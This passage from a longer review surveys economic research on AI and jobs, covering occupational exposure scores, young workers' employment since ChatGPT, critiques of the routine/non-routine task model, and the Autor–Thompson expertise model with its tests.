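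The middle score put about 80 percent of US workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures depend heavily on counting software that did not yet exist. According to the human raters, only 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49 percent did when additional software was included. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, gives the corresponding shares of jobs as 1.8 percent and just over 46 percent.

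Exposure means a person could work faster, so a high score does not show whether workers gain or lose. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the raters knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations, and that the 50 percent threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Weighting tasks equally produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

### Exposure rises with pay

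Frey and Osborne had found that risk falls with wages and education. Exposure to language models mostly rises with them. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much preparation they require, and the human raters' average β scores for these were:

| Preparation needed | Example | Typical income | Exposure (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Dishwasher | $30,000 | 0.06 |
| Some | Customer service representative | $38,000 | 0.16 |
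| Medium | Electrician | $55,000 | 0.26 |
| Considerable | Database administrator | $77,000 | 0.47 |
| Extensive | Lawyer | $82,000 | 0.43 |

Mathematicians are an extreme case. Frey and Osborne gave them about a 5 percent probability of automation because their work requires so much creativity. Ten years later, GPT-4 rated all their tasks as directly exposed.

The scores differ partly because some measure whether a technology could halve the time a task takes, while others measure whether it could automate a whole occupation, which is much harder. The technology also matters. Eloundou and colleagues noted that the earlier machine-learning scores had not risen with wages in this way. Language models cannot do physical work such as washing dishes. They mainly handle text and code, which well-paid people spend much of their time producing.

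With other measures held constant, exposure was still related to the old task categories. It was higher in occupations with more routine cognitive work and lower in those with more routine manual work. The work exposed to language models therefore included some office work that computers had already been taking over, as well as analytic work that the 2003 model expected computers to support.

These estimates date from early 2023, and the raters assumed models that could read only text, treating image tools as additional software. Newer scores are often based on how people use AI. Microsoft researchers analyzed 200,000 US conversations from 2024 with the company's Copilot assistant and scored occupations by how much of their work Copilot helped with, and how successfully. According to Broady and colleagues, the highest scores went to work such as writing, programming, sales and customer service,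 and the lowest to physical work. This broadly matches the earlier ratings.

Broady and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by the AI company Anthropic, based on its own usage data, that nearly 75 percent of programming tasks are automatable. But the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, which uses the 2024 ratings, estimates that AI could fully perform only about 1 percent of jobs without much oversight.

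### How the scores compare with later employment

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared the organization's risk estimates for 2012 with employment in 38 occupations across 21 countries. By 2019, employment had grown by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. The scores were informative on average but failed badly for food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk of any occupation and the second-fastest employment growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, possibly because automation made them more productive.

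The OECD tested its own job-level scores, so its result doesn't show that Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate was right. Broady and colleagues tested Frey and Osborne's scores directly, using US employment from 2019 to 2024. They had Copilot scores for the 80 occupations at the top and bottom of Microsoft's ranking, and could match 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's scores. Average employment fell by 3 percent in high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones.

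| Occupation | Frey–Osborne risk | Copilot score | Employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Models | 0.98 | 0.35 | +131% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

A single small occupation can shift these averages noticeably because they count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would be about −6 percent, the same as for the medium-risk group. The low-risk occupations did better with or without fashion models in the data, so Frey and Osborne's ranking seems to have had some predictive value, though little for individual occupations.

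The Copilot scores, by contrast, did not predict job losses. Total employment rose by 4 percent in the occupations with the highest scores and fell slightly in those with the lowest. But this was a poor test of generative AI's effect on jobs, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, more than halfway through the period, and the low-scoring occupations had lost almost 10 percent of their jobs in the first year of the pandemic.

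### Young workers after ChatGPT

More recent data suggest that an average across all workers can hide a large change for some of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records to study employment by age and exposure to AI. It reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms.

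In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. They divided occupations into five groups by their β scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall by the same measure was 15 percent.

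Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4 percent. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay changed little.

Critics have proposed several explanations other than AI, and the August revision includes tests of the main ones:

- **Interest rates** began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to them leaves the gap between the most and least exposed groups at 18 percentage points. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss effects on office work.
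- **Remote work** may make firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring in data from online profiles and job postings. In the payroll data, adjusting for it reduces the gap only to about 15 points.
- **Earlier trends** are visible too. Young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic relative to other jobs, then fell back. It had returned to its 2018–2019 position by November 2022, though, and then fell about 17 points further.
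- **Education** makes the most difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also hide part of AI's effect, if AI is best at what people learn in college.

Another problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) also acknowledged that the firm-adjusted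 estimates behind the 16 percent figure had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They present the pattern as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused it.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. In occupations where people mostly work with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this difference.

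Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern is no longer significant after adjusting for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that pattern remains after the same adjustment.

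## When machines learn unwritten rules: the criticism and the revised models

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified from tacit knowledge, much as Autor, Levy and Murnane distinguished routine from non-routine tasks in 2003. In the 2003 model, non-routine work was safe from computers only because nobody could write down its rules.

Critics argue that computers no longer need written rules. A system that learns from examples can do a task that exactly fits the 2003 definition of non-routine. For example, a machine can learn to recognize someone in a baby photograph, even though people still can't explain how they do it themselves.

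In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson say that before AI, the main tools that could learn from experience were work animals. An older medical diagnosis program built around ten variables would never detect that an eleventh mattered, but a machine learning system can find it in the data. They conclude that AI has "arguably overcome" Polanyi's paradox. AI may even have reversed the paradox, since AI systems mostly can't explain to people what they have learned. Autor calls this "Polanyi's revenge".

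The criticism also applies to wages in the 2003 model, where the price of computers limits only the routine wage. AI would limit the non-routine wage too. Suppose cheaper computers have raised the non-routine wage from 0.50 to 1.00 per unit of work. If an AI system can supply the same unit for 0.60, no firm will pay a person more than that, and most of the gain disappears.

### What the three economists said later

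Levy and Murnane kept the original distinction between routine and non-routine tasks in *Dancing with Robots* (2013). They expected human work to center on solving unstructured problems, working with new information, and non-routine manual tasks. A year later, Autor wrote that engineers could get around Polanyi's paradox either by simplifying a machine's surroundings so that it needed no judgment or by training it on examples. He took machine learning seriously but thought its results were still erratic. His later judgment with Thompson therefore marks a change in his position.

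Levy later coauthored *Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?* (Abrahams and Levy, 2024), on the effects of large language models. Autor and Thompson group it with the exposure studies, which generally predict that demand for workers will fall where machines could do many of their tasks.

In his October 2025 interview with Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section, Murnane recalled finding that reading and arithmetic had become more important between the 1970s and the 1990s, then added, "that's all pre-AI". He was talking about *Teaching the New Basic Skills*, his 1996 book with Levy, not the 2003 model. He did not propose a revised framework.

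### Driving as a test case

In 2014 Autor could still partly defend the 2003 paper's view of driving as non-routine work. He pointed out that Google's car relied on detailed maps that people had prepared in advance, so its engineers had in effect made the road more like an assembly line.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now sells rides in driverless cars in several US cities. The cars still use detailed maps, but they also depend on software trained on driving data to recognize other road users and predict what they will do. Nobody has written down all the rules for driving through traffic, so driving is still non-routine by the 2003 definition, even though machines now do it.

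Getting there took more than a decade of engineering. Learning from examples removes the need for written rules, but it doesn't make every non-routine task easy to automate.

### What workers use generative AI for

The best evidence on individual tasks in office work is a survey reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The survey covered about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten activities that O\*NET ranks as most important for their occupation. They marked the ones they did, then the ones they regularly used generative AI for.

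By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. The table shows some of the results by activity. Bick and colleagues did not sort activities into the 2003 categories, but most of those in the table are easy to classify.

| Activity | Closest 2003 category | Workers doing it who use generative AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents for technical information | Non-routine analytic | 61% |
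| Preparing research reports | Non-routine analytic | 61% |
| Resolving personnel or operational problems | Non-routine interactive | 40% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | Routine cognitive | 8% |
| Recording service or repair work | Routine cognitive | 0% |
| Driving trucks or other vehicles | Non-routine manual | 0% |

Heavy use in analytic work is by itself consistent with the 2003 model, in which computers make analysts more productive. But in that model computers helped by doing the routine part, such as finding documents for a lawyer to read. Workers now use AI for the reading, the analysis and the writing too. The survey can't show how much of the work AI takes over, because respondents reported only whether AI helps. It also covers only people who still do the task, so its figure for driving is 0 percent even though robotaxis are on the road.

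The low figures for clerical work are more surprising. Judging by exposure scores, about 54 percent of receptionists should use generative AI, but only 8 percent do. Bick and colleagues suggest privacy rules, standardized procedures and limited computer skills as reasons. Ordinary software may also do much of the rule-based work already, leaving less for a language model to add.

The survey also suggests a limit to any theory based only on tasks. The task explains about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the individual worker together explain 44 percent. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others in similar jobs hardly use it.

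### Was the line always relative?

Defenders of the 2003 model can reply that it was only about the computers of its time. The paper's phrase "not (yet)" supports this reading. On this view, AI has moved some tasks from the non-routine category to the routine one, and the model works as before.

Once machines can learn unwritten rules, it is unclear what "routine" means. If it still means "follows explicit programmed rules", robotaxis and language models are doing non-routine work, and the task model's prediction about that work has failed. Redefining it as "whatever machines can now do" makes the prediction impossible to disprove, because a task counts as routine as soon as a machine does it. Nobody in 2014 could have used that definition to predict which tasks machines would do next.

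The model is easier to defend if researchers find out what machines can do by testing them, without looking at wages or employment. They can then use the 2003 production function to predict what should happen to the people who do those tasks and to the people whose work complements them. That prediction could turn out wrong, so the model would still be testable. Frey and Osborne kept the production function in much this way when they replaced written rules with their engineering bottlenecks. However, the 2003 model would no longer explain why some tasks are hard for machines, and economists needed that explanation to identify those tasks in advance.

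### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, instead ask whether the tasks that machines take out of a job are harder or easier than the ones that remain. They define expertise as the task-specific knowledge a worker needs. It earns higher pay when it is scarce. Autor and Thompson (2026), in lecture slides also called *Expertise*, compare crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult could quickly learn to be a crossing guard.

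The model assumes that someone who can do a task can also do every easier one, but not necessarily harder ones. It also assumes that employers can't divide a job's tasks among several workers, so each worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines don't do. Finally, it assumes that every job includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines never take over.

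Put expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task up to *e*, and machines can do any expert task up to *I*. If a job's hardest task is at φ, a worker can do the job when

φ ≤ max(e, I)

Suppose a job's hardest task requires expertise of 0.6. While machines can only do tasks up to 0.3, workers still need expertise of at least 0.6. Machines do the easier half of the job's expert tasks cheaply, which makes workers more productive and raises their wage. The wage keeps rising until machines reach 0.6. Then only generic tasks are left, so people with less expertise enter the job, employment jumps, and the wage drops to what other jobs without expertise pay.

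Removing a job's simple tasks therefore raises its wage and lowers its employment, at least relative to jobs that have opened up to everyone. Removing its expert tasks does the reverse. In the older task models, losing any kind of task reduces demand for the workers who did it.

Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but left them with different kinds of work. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the harder work of resolving discrepancies. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking after computers took over pricing and record-keeping, which had been the most demanding part of their work.

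| | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 | Change | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

The wages are adjusted for inflation. Inventory clerks were the better-paid group in 1980.

This fits the model well, but other explanations fit too. Online retail has created many warehouse jobs, which probably accounts for some of the growth in inventory clerks. Firms may also need fewer accounting clerks because each one now gets more done. The model rules this out by assuming that demand for a job's output grows enough to absorb higher productivity, but Autor and Thompson concede that this explanation is plausible.

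### Measuring expertise from words

To test the model on more than two jobs, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise for thousands of tasks. They used the vocabulary of the task descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they often discuss and other people rarely do, so a description that needs rare words, concentrated in a few subjects, probably describes expert work. The measure starts from an index of how common a word is:

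SFI = 10 × (log₁₀U + 4)

*U* is roughly the word's frequency per million words, adjusted downward if it appears in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61 on the index and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted the index from 100, so that higher numbers mean more expertise, and averaged it over the words in each task and the tasks in each job. Some simple words, such as "mop", are also rare in print, so they corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know.

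They then compared the 1977 DOT with the 2018 O\*NET, using a language model to match tasks by meaning. If a 1977 task had no close match in 2018, they counted it as removed. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

The expertise measure is ingenious but rough. It ranks dental assistants well above computer scientists. Managers' tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans", and among managers, higher scores are associated with slightly lower pay. Across all 303 occupations, though, each additional standard deviation of expertise was associated with wages 16 log points higher in 1980 and 31 higher in 2018. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* presents these figures as adjusted for education, but in the original paper they are unadjusted. The adjustment reduces them to about 14 and 17.

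Changes over time also went in the predicted directions. If a job's required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its wage tended to rise by nearly 2 percent and its employment to fall by about 5 percent, relative to other jobs. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with both pay and employment rising in jobs that gained tasks. After allowing for other factors, changes in expertise explained only about 4 percent of the remaining variation in wage growth across jobs.

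### An answer to the wage puzzle

The expertise model could explain why employment fell in routine jobs but wages often didn't. Routine tasks were the hardest part of some jobs and the easiest part of others, so automating them should have raised wages in some jobs and lowered them in others.

For each occupation, Autor and Thompson calculated how its average expertise in 1977 would have changed if all its routine tasks had disappeared. Relative wages later fell in occupations where this calculation showed a loss of expertise and rose where it showed a gain. This is good evidence for the model's wage predictions, because the calculation uses only tasks from 1977, before the wage changes.

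The evidence for the employment prediction is weaker. In the same test, the predicted effect on employment is close to zero and not statistically significant. It becomes large and significant only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations with extreme job losses, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, which they noticed while examining the data. Dropping them is defensible as an exploratory step, but the model doesn't fit what happened to telephone operators. Machines took over nearly the whole job and left no generic tasks for less skilled workers to move into. If AI does the same to other occupations, the model will predict the effects on them poorly.

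### Junior programmers and novice lawyers

All of this evidence ends in 2018, before language models were in wide use. Autor and Thompson have since applied the model to software engineers. Writing standard code is one of the easier tasks for senior engineers, so handing it to AI should raise their pay. For junior engineers, it is the task that requires the most expertise, so automating it should lower entry-level wages. Automation could also raise employment, as people who know what they want to build but have little technical training enter the field.

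So far the evidence on young workers doesn't fit the model. In the US payroll data used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell while their base pay barely changed. AI may not be the cause. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) cites studies from Denmark and Australia that find little evidence that it is. Wages may also adjust slowly, but neither possibility is evidence for the model.

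A defender of the model could instead treat junior and senior engineers as one occupation. AI would then be removing the occupation's simpler tasks and raising the skill needed to enter it, which fits the fall in hiring. But the model gives opposite predictions depending on where a researcher draws the boundary of an occupation, so the result counts as a prediction only if the researcher sets that boundary before seeing the data.

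The model also takes the supply of expertise as fixed, so it can't show whether AI helps beginners become experts. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment with patent lawyers, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms enrolled and 91 completed the three months. A random two-thirds received an AI drafting assistant. Independent attorneys graded the drafts without knowing who had used it. Access to the assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

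The researchers then tested the lawyers' judgment without the tool. Only those with at least seven years in practice had improved on average. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* (2026), Autor described AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". The result needs repeating elsewhere because Google built the assistant, paid the study's direct costs and employed the other six authors, and because about a third of the lawyers did not finish.

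The patent result also contrasts with research on customer support. Leigh reports that an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. Autor and Thompson interpret that research as showing that novices reached mastery sooner. If the patent result holds more widely, firms could get better work from beginners while training fewer of them to become experts.

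### Other places to draw the line

Several economists still sort tasks by what machines can do, but have replaced written rules with another criterion. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Hard-to-learn tasks depend on context and have no objective outcome from which a machine can learn. Acemoglu predicts that the gains in early experiments, which mostly involved easy-to-learn tasks, will not carry over fully to the rest of the economy. He estimated that productivity would rise by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years, or 0.53 percent after allowing for hard-to-learn tasks.

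In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu divide work by whether anyone can measure its results. They expect machines to take over measurable work, even when it is creative or analytical. People's ability to check machines' output would then become the scarce resource, so pay should rise for those who can verify the work and take responsibility for it. That prediction does not follow from either the 2003 model or Acemoglu's distinction.

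A taxonomy from George Washington University separates a task's cognitive difficulty from the obstacles to deploying AI and from regulation, which allows for tasks that people keep doing even though AI could do them. Prescribing medical treatments or devices is a likely example from the survey by Bick and colleagues. Based on exposure scores, about 26 percent of the workers who do this task would be expected to use generative AI for it, but only 5 percent do. Bick and colleagues think regulation, privacy and liability may be limiting its use.
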